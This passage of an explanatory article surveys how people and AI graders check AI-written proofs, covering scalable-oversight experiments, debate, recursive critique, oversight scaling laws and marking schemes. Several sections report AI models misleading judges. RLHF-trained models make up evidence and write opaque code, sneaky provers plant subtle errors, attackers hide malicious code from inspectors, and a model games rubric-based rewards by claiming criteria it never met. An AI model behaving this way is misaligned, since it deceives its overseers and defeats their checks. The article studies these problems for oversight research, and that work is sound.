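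Trombetti wants the site to give separate credit to the person who generates a proof, the person who verifies it and the person who makes it understandable. Trombetti considers turning fifty pages of AI output into a clear five-page argument a real intellectual contribution by the mathematician who does it. Journal referees usually work anonymously and have little to show for months of checking, so public credit might ease the refereeing burden by persuading more people to check proofs.

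He does not think Lean makes such a site unnecessary. A formal proof can establish that a theorem is true without helping a reader see why it is true or which part of the argument might be useful elsewhere. He argues that students learn mathematics by reading proofs and could not learn it from certificates of correctness alone.

Trombetti has posted several AI-written solutions to group theory problems on the site without checking every detail, hoping that someone interested will. This also leaves the checking to others, although anyone who reads the solutions there has chosen to take part. A dull or badly written proof may still find no reader. If visitors pick whatever interests them, the number of errors they find will depend on their choices, as it did with OpenAI's release.

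A site like this could still provide the missing denominator if it recorded every serious reading, including those that found no errors. A list of who had read which sections, and how closely, would let researchers separate manuscripts that had passed several careful checks from those that nobody had opened. Hiding each verdict until a second reader had reached their own would help avoid the anchoring seen in school examinations.

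## Experiments with judges who know less than the system they judge

Readers who accept one of OpenAI's manuscripts usually can't check their verdict, because nobody knows the correct one yet. Researchers can get around this problem by using judges who lack the knowledge or time to answer a question themselves. These judges assess an AI system's answer, while specialists supply the correct answer. The judges are then somewhat like an expert reading a proof beyond their level, but the researchers can count their mistakes.

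Ajeya Cotra, who works on the risks of advanced AI, proposed this design in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the AI system is more capable than the judges but less capable than the specialists. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman and colleagues, reports an early test in which people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions on many subjects, or questions about a long text they had little time to read. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

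In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation for this result than successful oversight. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Many may have answered the questions they knew and copied the assistant's answers to the rest.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 47.5%. An assistant gets 70% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the assistant on the rest, they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%. This beats both scores, though the person never assessed the assistant's reasoning. The gain over the assistant comes entirely from questions the person knows and the assistant gets wrong, so it disappears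 once the assistant knows everything the person knows.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions whose answers their judges were unlikely to know, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after talking to an OpenAI chatbot. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot answered exactly three of the four correctly. The judges knew it was usually right, but not always.

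The judges got 55% right alone and 71% with the chatbot's help. The chatbot itself got 75%, so the judges would have scored higher by always copying its answers.

The best test of oversight is the 192 questions on which the chatbot's own answer was wrong. The judges answered only 72 of these correctly (37.5%), compared with about 82% when the chatbot was right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had argued for the correct answer during the conversation, so the judge may not have caught an error. In another 40, the judge had got the chatbot to contradict itself, worked out the answer by combining its replies, or both.

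Half the judges had first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. They weren't significantly more accurate overall than the other judges, but they were right more often when the chatbot's own answer was wrong. The probabilities they gave for their answers were less accurate, perhaps because they moved less towards an answer that was usually correct. In a second experiment, people checked an AI system's long answers by searching the web. They became more confident even in wrong answers.

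The judges correctly believed that the chatbot was usually right, and acting on this belief helped them on most questions but made them worse at catching the chatbot's errors. An expert who grades a strong model's proofs faces the same difficulty, because reasonably expecting the next proof to be correct makes a flaw easier to miss.

### Training a model on people's approval

The judges' mistakes do more harm when a company uses their verdicts to train a model, as DeepSeek did with its experts' grades. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works similarly. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and its predictions serve as rewards for training the first model. The first model may then learn to give wrong answers that people approve of.

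*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In another, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on test cases of their own. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, rather than from human ratings, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests.

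| Task and source of the reward | False acceptance before training | After | Judges' overall error rate before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Judges approved the trained models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models had barely become more accurate. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they do not simply reflect a change in which questions it got wrong. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they did not put in less effort.

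After training, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so judges relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One faulty program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the model's solution to the same problem before training.

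#### A flaw in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering model had little chance to learn to answer correctly. During training it received only the start of each passage, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The model that predicted the ratings was not given any of the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible.

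They repaired one of the two question-answering set-ups by supplying the full text and using a newer model that could read it. Accuracy then rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they gave the newer model the cut passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with human judges, so it is unknown how often people would accept the errors that remained after the repair. They also did not retrain the programming model, although they found that its training had cut off about a third of the programming problems too.

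Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can reward misleading answers, but think the reported effect is much too large. So the original figures are a poor guide to training in which the ratings usually reflect the truth. Wen and colleagues themselves found that models trained on correctness misled people far less often with their wrong answers. The original figures may be more relevant when a judge can't follow a proof, since approval then also depends mostly on how the argument sounds.

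*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar conflict between approval and honesty in different tests. After a model was trained on feedback, evaluators gave more than 80% of its responses the top rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. The study measured the model's language, but not how many errors the evaluators missed.

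### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A company can also reward a model for making its work easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained an OpenAI model on primary-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

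The team then trained two models against each other in rounds. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, played either a helpful role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, or a sneaky role, in which it was rewarded for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated the same way. The next verifier trained on solutions from both roles, so it learned to reject some kinds of incorrect solutions that had fooled the previous one. Ideally, the helpful prover would write only correct solutions, and the verifier would accept all of them and reject every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. In practice, the team settled for low rates of false rejection and false acceptance.

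Solutions that were easy for the small verifier to check were also easier for people to check. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose errors had become more subtle, such as a single mistake in turning words into an equation. The result for the sneaky prover comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

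The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a separate model to translate its solutions into a checkable form. The solutions kept their accuracy and appeared easier to check, but the paper leaves testing this with people to future work.

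The method requires knowing the right answers during training and choosing a verifier of suitable size. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were hard for people to read. A mathematician reading a research proof may lack both time and knowledge, but these judges could presumably have solved most of the problems themselves with more time. The experiment therefore tests a shortage of time more than a shortage of knowledge.

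### Evidence, verdicts and written critiques

If the solution can't be made clearer, another AI system can help the judge check it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared kinds of help for people fact-checking AI-written sentences in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The team at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict, and they showed different parts of its output to different groups of people. The main comparison used 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence in its verdict was lowest.

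Unaided people judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly. Those who saw only search results and quoted evidence judged 73.3% correctly, the only significant improvement among the nine kinds of help. People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when the verdict was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out. When the fact-checker was wrong, people who saw only the evidence were about as accurate as unaided people (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

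The benefit did not last. When the team returned to the same pool of people, who were now more practised, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences where the fact-checker had the lowest confidence, evidence no longer helped, and showing people the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Experts may therefore be distracted by help that is useful to beginners.

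People still helped because they and the AI found different sentences hard. The AI fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Using a majority vote of several people for the 280 sentences it was unsure about raised this to 89.3%, and showing those people the evidence raised it to 91.3%. But this works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its errors, because people never see a flaw that the AI confidently misses.

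#### When the judge sees the critique

*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026) asked students to write hints about incorrect data science solutions. Without help, about 45% of the hints identified none of the mistakes. The share was 25% when students saw an AI-written hint from the start, and 12.5% when they wrote their own hint first and then revised it with AI help. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the students who wrote their own hint first produced significantly better hints than the unaided group. Olympiad coordinators and team leaders similarly mark each script on their own before they meet.

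A critique can also save an expert much of the search for errors. When Bianchi and colleagues showed experts 316 possible errors that their AI checker had flagged in 60 published papers, the experts confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. They disagreed with the checker, and with one another, about which errors were substantive. The experts could assess objections that earlier readers may never have thought to raise. But the 83% figure accounts for false alarms, not for errors the checker missed.

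Even competent readers may need some preparation to read critically. In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (2026), many groups of students accepted an AI's solution largely because it looked polished and organised, and showed no clear sign of having checked the physics. Students who were asked for a critique paid more attention to missing definitions and skipped steps.

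It is uncertain whether critics will keep up with the models they criticise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were better critics but also gave answers that were harder to criticise.

### Debate between two AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Supporters of this method hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, which would give the honest side an advantage even when the judge knows little. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

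Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges on ten scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life. The 507 people across their experiments were not experts. In the main debate experiment, each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

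| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, group majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain for individual judges was statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because their accuracy before the debate was below the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic. If every judge had guessed after the debate, accuracy would have risen to 50%, which is about half the gain. Judging from the percentages, there were 92 judges in this condition, and with so few, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. People with a single adviser began at 51%, so guessing could not have raised their accuracy.

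The group votes are stronger evidence that judges learned something from the debates, because their accuracy was further above 50%. Discussion did not improve accuracy in the deliberation experiment, where it was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after discussion. Confidence was also informative. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made little more than a quarter of the judgements.

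Debate did not reliably help AI judges. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for a small open model, Gemma-3-4B.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges with mainstream or sceptical views assessed claims about COVID-19. They were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser. A single persuasive adviser can talk people out of correct beliefs. The accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the adviser disagreed with them.

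Debate has had mixed results in other studies. Carro and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. When judges could see everything, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer directly. The fact-checking experiment also included a short debate, which neither helped people when the AI's verdict was right nor hurt them when it was wrong. A proof is like the case without hidden text because the judge can read every line, although the debaters may understand those lines much better.

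#### What to compare debate with

The comparison with consultancy favours debate, because an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time leaves the judge with no one to correct them. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure anyway. If an AI system is usually truthful, a judge who believes everything it says will be very accurate while providing no oversight at all. They propose to measure how much better the system does by arguing for the truth:

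score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

The measure is ln p(true) − ln p(false), where p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the AI argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the AI argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives a difference of zero. Debate did best on this measure in a small test with 100 questions, but the judge was an AI model.

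### Critiques of critiques

Checking a critique may be easier than writing one, because the critique has already picked out the steps that matter. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether this advantage continues for critiques of critiques and at higher levels. Their 32 judges were graduates, and most labelled data full-time. At the first level, a judge compared two worked solutions to a multiple-choice question and chose an answer. At the next, a judge also saw two such comparisons and assessed them, and so on.

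| Task and author of the earlier levels | Answering alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | One level higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, people | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Harder mathematics, smaller AI model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Harder mathematics, larger AI model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| Advanced English, smaller AI model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

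Part of the rise in the top row comes from having more people work on each question. A majority vote among seven people who answered the school mathematics questions independently was right 85.9% of the time, and a vote among three critiques of critiques was right 91.2% of the time. Each task had only 64 questions, so the last level's 93.8% is less than two questions better than that second vote.

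When AI models wrote the earlier levels, the highest level did worse than the one before it. The drops are only one to three questions each, so they could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that checking keeps getting easier. The larger model alone answered 63.3% of the harder mathematics questions correctly, and people with its critiques did better by at most about seven points. Wen, Lou and colleagues find the results encouraging, but a mistake shared by both critiques could mislead evaluators at every higher level.

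### Modelling the skill gap

If oversight depends on the difference in skill between the judge and the system, a formula might predict how quickly it fails. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it. They give each player an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. The overseer's chance of winning is

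p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

where G is the overseer's rating at the game and H is the other system's. With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If the system's rating is 400 points higher, p = 1 / (1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at a particular game, which does not always rise with general ability. The model assumes that skill stays flat until a player reaches some minimum of general ability, then rises steadily with that ability, and then levels off. An overseer therefore has a better chance in a game where general ability helps it more than it helps its opponent.

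Engels and colleagues had AI models play four such games against one another. In debate, models with more general ability were better judges, but they were no better at fooling judges when they debated. In a game about hiding malicious functions in code, general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. More able attackers mostly got better at writing hidden functions that worked, not at making them harder to detect.

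The paper also considers a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, and whether the chain helps depends on the game. Splitting a 400-point gap into two 200-point steps gives a 24% chance of success at each step and 6% overall, worse than the 9% for a single step. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds half the time, while each of two steps succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 58%. For a 400-point gap in general ability, the researchers estimate that the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate but only about 9% to 14% in the other three games.

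These numbers do not carry over to people who grade proofs. All the players were AI models, and a popularity ranking of chatbots stood in for general ability. A single rating also can't represent a specialist who judges proofs well in one field and badly in another, or the difference between a clearly written proof and an obscure one. Multiplying the probabilities for each step assumes the steps fail independently, but models in a chain may share blind spots. A model that writes a proof may be trying to get it right rather than to fool the judge, so the overseer's loss rate in such a game is not a false acceptance rate.

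### Is checking easier than producing?

People judged answers from other people and AI systems much better than they could answer alone, which supports the view that checking is easier than producing. On the harder mathematics task, they scored 44% alone and 69% when comparing two solutions from the larger AI model. But the solutions also gave them answers to copy. A more useful test for oversight compares the judge with someone who simply trusts the system.

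By that standard, the advantage of checking is small and depends on the situation. People with a chatbot did four points worse than the chatbot alone on questions about law, medicine and Lojban. They did better than an AI fact-checker only on sentences where the fact-checker was unsure. These results fit the opposing view that a judge who doesn't know enough to produce an answer also lacks much of what they need to find its flaws.

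Experts grading proofs may do better than these judges. Most of the judges had only minutes, and many lacked basic facts about the subject, while a mathematician can spend weeks on a proof, look up theorems and test doubtful steps on examples. Experts also still have some advantage over AI models in finding flaws. Researchers have had experts identify the errors in collections of long flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. On some of these collections, the experts did better than the best AI models tested, though newer models may have caught up.

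Proofs are harder to judge in one respect, though, because a referee usually has only one proof and nothing to compare it with. In most of these experiments, judges chose between two or more answers, one of them correct, so they could succeed by noticing which looked weaker.

*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that checking a research paper may not be much easier than writing it, and imagines an AI system that produces 100 papers a day, one of which contains a subtle error. Suppose a referee who reads them all has a 70% chance of catching that error and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct papers. The referee would reject about five correct papers a day and at most one flawed one, so nearly nine in ten rejections would be mistaken. As models improve, a rejection without an explanation becomes weaker evidence that a proof is wrong, so the judge has to identify the false step so that others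 can check it.

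## Marking schemes and rubrics

A marking scheme, which AI researchers usually call a rubric, breaks one large judgement into several smaller ones and sets in advance how many points each is worth. Two judges who disagree about whether a proof deserves 4 or 6 out of 7 may easily agree on whether it contains a particular step.

The usual proof that √2 is irrational makes a small example. Suppose √2 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor. Squaring gives p² = 2q², so p² is even. Odd numbers have odd squares, so p is even too, say p = 2r. Then 4r² = 2q², which gives q² = 2r², so q is also even. But then p and q share the factor 2, which contradicts the assumption. A scheme for this proof could be:

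| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Assumes √2 = p/q with no common factor | 1 |
| Derives p² = 2q² | 1 |
| Shows that p is even, with a reason | 2 |
| Substitutes p = 2r and shows that q is even | 2 |
| Points out that the shared factor contradicts the assumption | 1 |

The third step requires a reason because the same inference fails for some other numbers. For example, 4 divides 2² but does not divide 2. A student who assumed that 4 divides p whenever it divides p² could "prove" that √4 is irrational.

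Now suppose a student writes √2 = p/q, correctly shows that p and q are both even, and concludes that this is impossible. The student never said that the fraction was in lowest terms, so p and q could both be even, as in 6/4. Under the scheme, the attempt loses the first and last points and scores 5. Without the scheme, one judge might see a slip that a few words would fix and give 6, while another might say the argument never reaches a contradiction and give 2. The scheme also reminds judges to check for the assumption, which they could easily miss because mathematicians supply it without thinking. But it can't show that 5 is the right mark for a proof that doesn't work.

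### Which schemes go with agreement

In *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, Bramley (2008) studied 38 examination papers from two Cambridge Assessment boards. Team leaders had re-marked a sample of each marker's scripts, which gave more than 114,000 pairs of marks on individual questions. Bramley compared what he calls objective questions, which have a single acceptable answer, with questions whose mark scheme lists points that earn credit, which the marker must recognise in the candidate's words.

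| Marks available | Same mark, objective questions | Same mark, points-based questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 92.0% |
| 4 | 97.0% | 89.7% |

Agreement falls about as much as it would if each mark were a separate decision with the same chance of error. Four independent decisions at 96.7% would give about 87% agreement, slightly less than the 89.7% that Bramley observed.

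Agreement was also lower when a scheme listed more valid points than there were marks. On points-based questions worth one or two marks, the difference was about four percentage points. The ratio of valid points to marks, the number of marks and the type of question together accounted for most of the variation that Bramley could explain.

Extra detail in a scheme did not always go with higher agreement. Notes about acceptable variants went with slightly higher agreement on most points-based questions but lower agreement on objective ones. Agreement on objective questions was also lower when the scheme listed specific wrong answers. Markers quickly matching answers to a key may overlook such exceptions, or examiners may add notes to questions that tend to produce confusing answers. Bramley did not vary the schemes experimentally, so his data cannot separate these explanations.

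He also warns that changing a question to raise agreement can make it worse. If a question asks for two types of rock, the scheme has to allow any two of igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. Asking for two types other than igneous would leave only one acceptable pair and should make marking more consistent. But a pupil who knows only igneous and one other type would lose a mark.

### Schemes drafted by an AI model

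Writing a marking scheme by hand takes time, as the IMO's coordinators found, so Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro draft schemes from known solutions in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Their collection, ProofBench, contains 435 solutions by three AI models to 145 problems from six competitions, including the IMO and the Putnam. Each scheme lists steps that earn up to 7 points in total, observations that earn nothing, and deductions for particular mistakes.

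Experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and high-quality. If that rate holds for the whole collection, about 22 problems, with 65 solutions in total, had noticeably faulty schemes. The most serious recurring fault in early drafts was giving points for stating a lemma without proving it.

Three experts with national olympiad or Putnam-level experience graded the solutions, using the schemes as a reference. For the 41% of solutions graded by more than one expert, the marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. That is close to the 85% in the USAMO study by Ospanov and colleagues, which used the same scale. The experts could also consult an AI model's judgement of each solution, which may have made their marks more similar.

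Ma and colleagues then tested how much a scheme helps an AI grader. The table shows how far, on average, each grader's marks were from the experts' marks, in points out of 7.

| AI grader | No aids | Reference solution | Scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
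| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Without a marking scheme or reference solution, all six models gave scores that were too high on average. The scheme helped every model more than the solution did, and only o3 did better with both than with the scheme alone. For example, o3 gave one Putnam proof 7 points without aids but only 1 with both, because it then detected that a crucial inequality fails for some values.

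Part of this gain may come from using the same scheme as the experts. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution and a newly drafted scheme, its average error was 1.16 or 1.20 points, depending on which model had drafted the scheme. Adding a new scheme to the reference solution therefore reduced the error by only 0.13 to 0.17 points, compared with 0.37 for the experts' scheme. Unless the new schemes were lower in quality, more than half of the gain came from matching how the experts divided up the points. This split is rough because each average is uncertain by more than 0.1 points.

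The team's best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five marks from o3 with both aids. To test it, the team had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and asked ProofGrader to pick the best proof for each problem. Human experts gave its picks an average of 4.14 points. The proofs that the experts rated highest averaged 4.62, and those picked by a grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48.

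### Where a rubric helps most

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, avoided the problem of a shared scheme because their human graders had not used the rubrics that the AI grader wrote for itself. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solutions from MathArena and on 90 solutions to problems that countries had proposed for the IMO. The simplest version of the grader read a solution and marked it in a single step. The fullest version first grouped several known solutions by approach and chose the group closest to the solution being graded. It then broke that approach into main ideas, divided 7 points among them, and graded the solution.

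| Method | Weighted kappa with human marks, MathArena | Weighted kappa with human marks, IMO proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Similar known solution, no rubric | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Similar known solution and rubric | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| More points for ideas that are harder to find | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Points for intermediate results reached | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Averaging several single-step marks did not consistently help, so the extra computing involved in the longer method does not explain the improvement.

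Most of the gain was in grading partial credit. The single-step grader was generally too generous to weak work, and it almost never gave less than 3 points to a solution that made some progress. But it could already tell complete solutions from incomplete ones fairly well, so a rubric may add less for a reader who only wants to know whether a proof is correct.

### University-level proofs and generous judges

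AI judges were much less reliable at deciding whether a university-level proof should pass, even with a rubric. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected five AI models' solutions to 272 advanced undergraduate and early graduate problems. Forty-eight experts graded the solutions from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. Seven AI judges then graded the same solutions.

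The experts passed 67.7% of the solutions, while Llama 4 Maverick, the most generous AI judge, passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers considered the strongest judge, passed 38.0% of the solutions the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the solutions the experts had failed and rejected 12.3% of those they had passed. The experts had failed about 18% of the solutions it passed.

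In one algebra proof, a model assumed what it had to show, that a certain map leaves every rational number unchanged. The expert gave the proof half marks because of this circularity, which all seven AI judges missed. Another solution stopped mid-word, just after saying it would prove both directions of the theorem. Experts scored such fragments 0, but several AI judges gave this one between 0.5 and 0.75, partly for setting up the problem correctly.

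GPT-5.2 Pro drafted two rubrics for each problem in *QEDBench*, and experts revised them. The expert rubric reflected specialists' general standards and let a proof use standard graduate-level theorems and skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course-specific rubric penalised solutions for using advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course-specific one. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that AI judges mostly grade according to their built-in tendencies, whichever rubric they are given. According to a summary of the paper for general readers, stricter written rubrics do not fully solve this problem.

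The comparison suggests only that rewording a rubric changes an AI judge's marks very little. The human experts graded under the expert rubric alone, so a judge that applied the course-specific rubric perfectly could have correlated less well with them. The study also had no condition without a rubric, so its result is compatible with the finding from ProofBench that having a scheme helps a great deal.

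### Correct proofs that a scheme does not anticipate

A different proof that √2 is irrational also starts from p² = 2q², then counts how many times 2 appears as a factor on each side. Any square contains the factor 2 an even number of times, so the count is even on the left and odd on the right. This is impossible, because a number has only one factorisation into primes. The proof is complete and does not need the fraction to be in lowest terms. But a judge who applied the scheme above literally would give it only 1 point, for deriving p² = 2q², which is 4 fewer than the flawed attempt would get.

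The experts who reviewed the ProofBench schemes noticed a milder form of this problem. Gemini's schemes usually gave partial credit for steps along the official solution. For one 2024 olympiad problem, the competition's scheme instead gave credit for the strength of the bound proved, so a contestant who proved a weaker bound by an unexpected method could earn points only under that scheme.

One remedy is to write a separate list of steps for each known approach and give the solution its highest score from any list. This doesn't help with an approach that nobody foresaw. Ma and colleagues therefore told both human and AI graders to treat the scheme as guidance. In the instructions for AI graders, they call it "advisory guidance, not a script" and ask graders to match an unfamiliar step to the listed step that serves the same purpose.

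That instruction requires the grader to understand both approaches. o3's average error was 0.96 points with flexible instructions and 1.10 when it had to follow the scheme strictly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did slightly better with the strict instructions. A weaker judge may be safer following the scheme literally, even though this means undervaluing some unusual proofs.

An unsolved problem has no known solution from which to write a marking scheme. A judge could draft one from the submitted proof, but if the proof leaves out a necessary step, the scheme probably will too. Anyone who reads one of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts without a solution to compare it with faces this problem. Judges can still use general standards, such as First Proof's four verdicts, which depend on how hard an error would be to repair and so don't require a list of steps. But the judge must still decide how serious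 each gap is, which a marking scheme would have settled in advance.

### When judges share the scheme's mistake

If the scheme for √2 had not mentioned lowest terms, every judge who followed it would have given the flawed attempt full marks, and they would all have agreed.

Suppose two judges grade flawed proofs without a marking scheme, and each independently misses the flaw 20% of the time. They agree on 68% of the proofs, and both miss the flaw in 4%. They then receive schemes that identify the flaw in 90% of cases, and follow them exactly. Now they agree on every proof, and each judge's error rate falls to 10%. But they make the same errors, so both miss the flaw in 10% of the proofs, up from 4%, and the second judge no longer catches any flaw that the first misses.

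The two judges' grades would be more independent if the second judge graded without the scheme, or with one that somebody else wrote from a different solution. The two judges would then agree less often, but some of their disagreements would reveal faults in a scheme.

### Training a model on a rubric

Companies can also use rubrics to reward a model during training. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small proof-writing model this way in *QED-Nano*. Gemini 3 Pro wrote marking schemes for about 5,000 olympiad-style problems, and a second AI model used them to score each attempt out of 7. Partial credit lets a model learn from attempts that fall short of a full proof. The trained model scored 45% on ProofBench's problems, and 63% when it could reason for much longer. However, ProofBench uses the same kind of marking scheme as the training problems, so the scores might not reveal whether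 the model had merely learned to meet the schemes' criteria.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found clear signs of this in medicine and science. They trained a model on rubrics and compared its answers with the original model's. In medicine, AI judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the prompts, while the same kind of judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

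The rubrics' weighting may explain the decline. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. The study found a correlation, which does not prove that this imbalance caused the decline.

Judges used in training also gave rubric credit too easily, and a stronger judge reduced this problem but did not remove it. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly earned credit that three stronger AI models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. The share stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong judge. The weak judge typically gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, implied something without stating it, or merely mentioned the right topic.

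All the judges in this study were AI models and none of the tasks were proofs, so the percentages do not carry over to mathematics. But marking schemes for proofs also mostly list things that should be present. Even without training against a scheme, ProofGrader sometimes gave high marks to proofs that closely followed the scheme's structure but rested on a false central claim.

In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly wrote, as training went on, that its answers met the rubric when the derivation the rubric asked for was missing. In response, the researchers regraded such answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each item. Late in training, all eight of the model's answers received full credit on 41.2% of the prompts, so the rubric no longer separated better answers from worse ones on those prompts.

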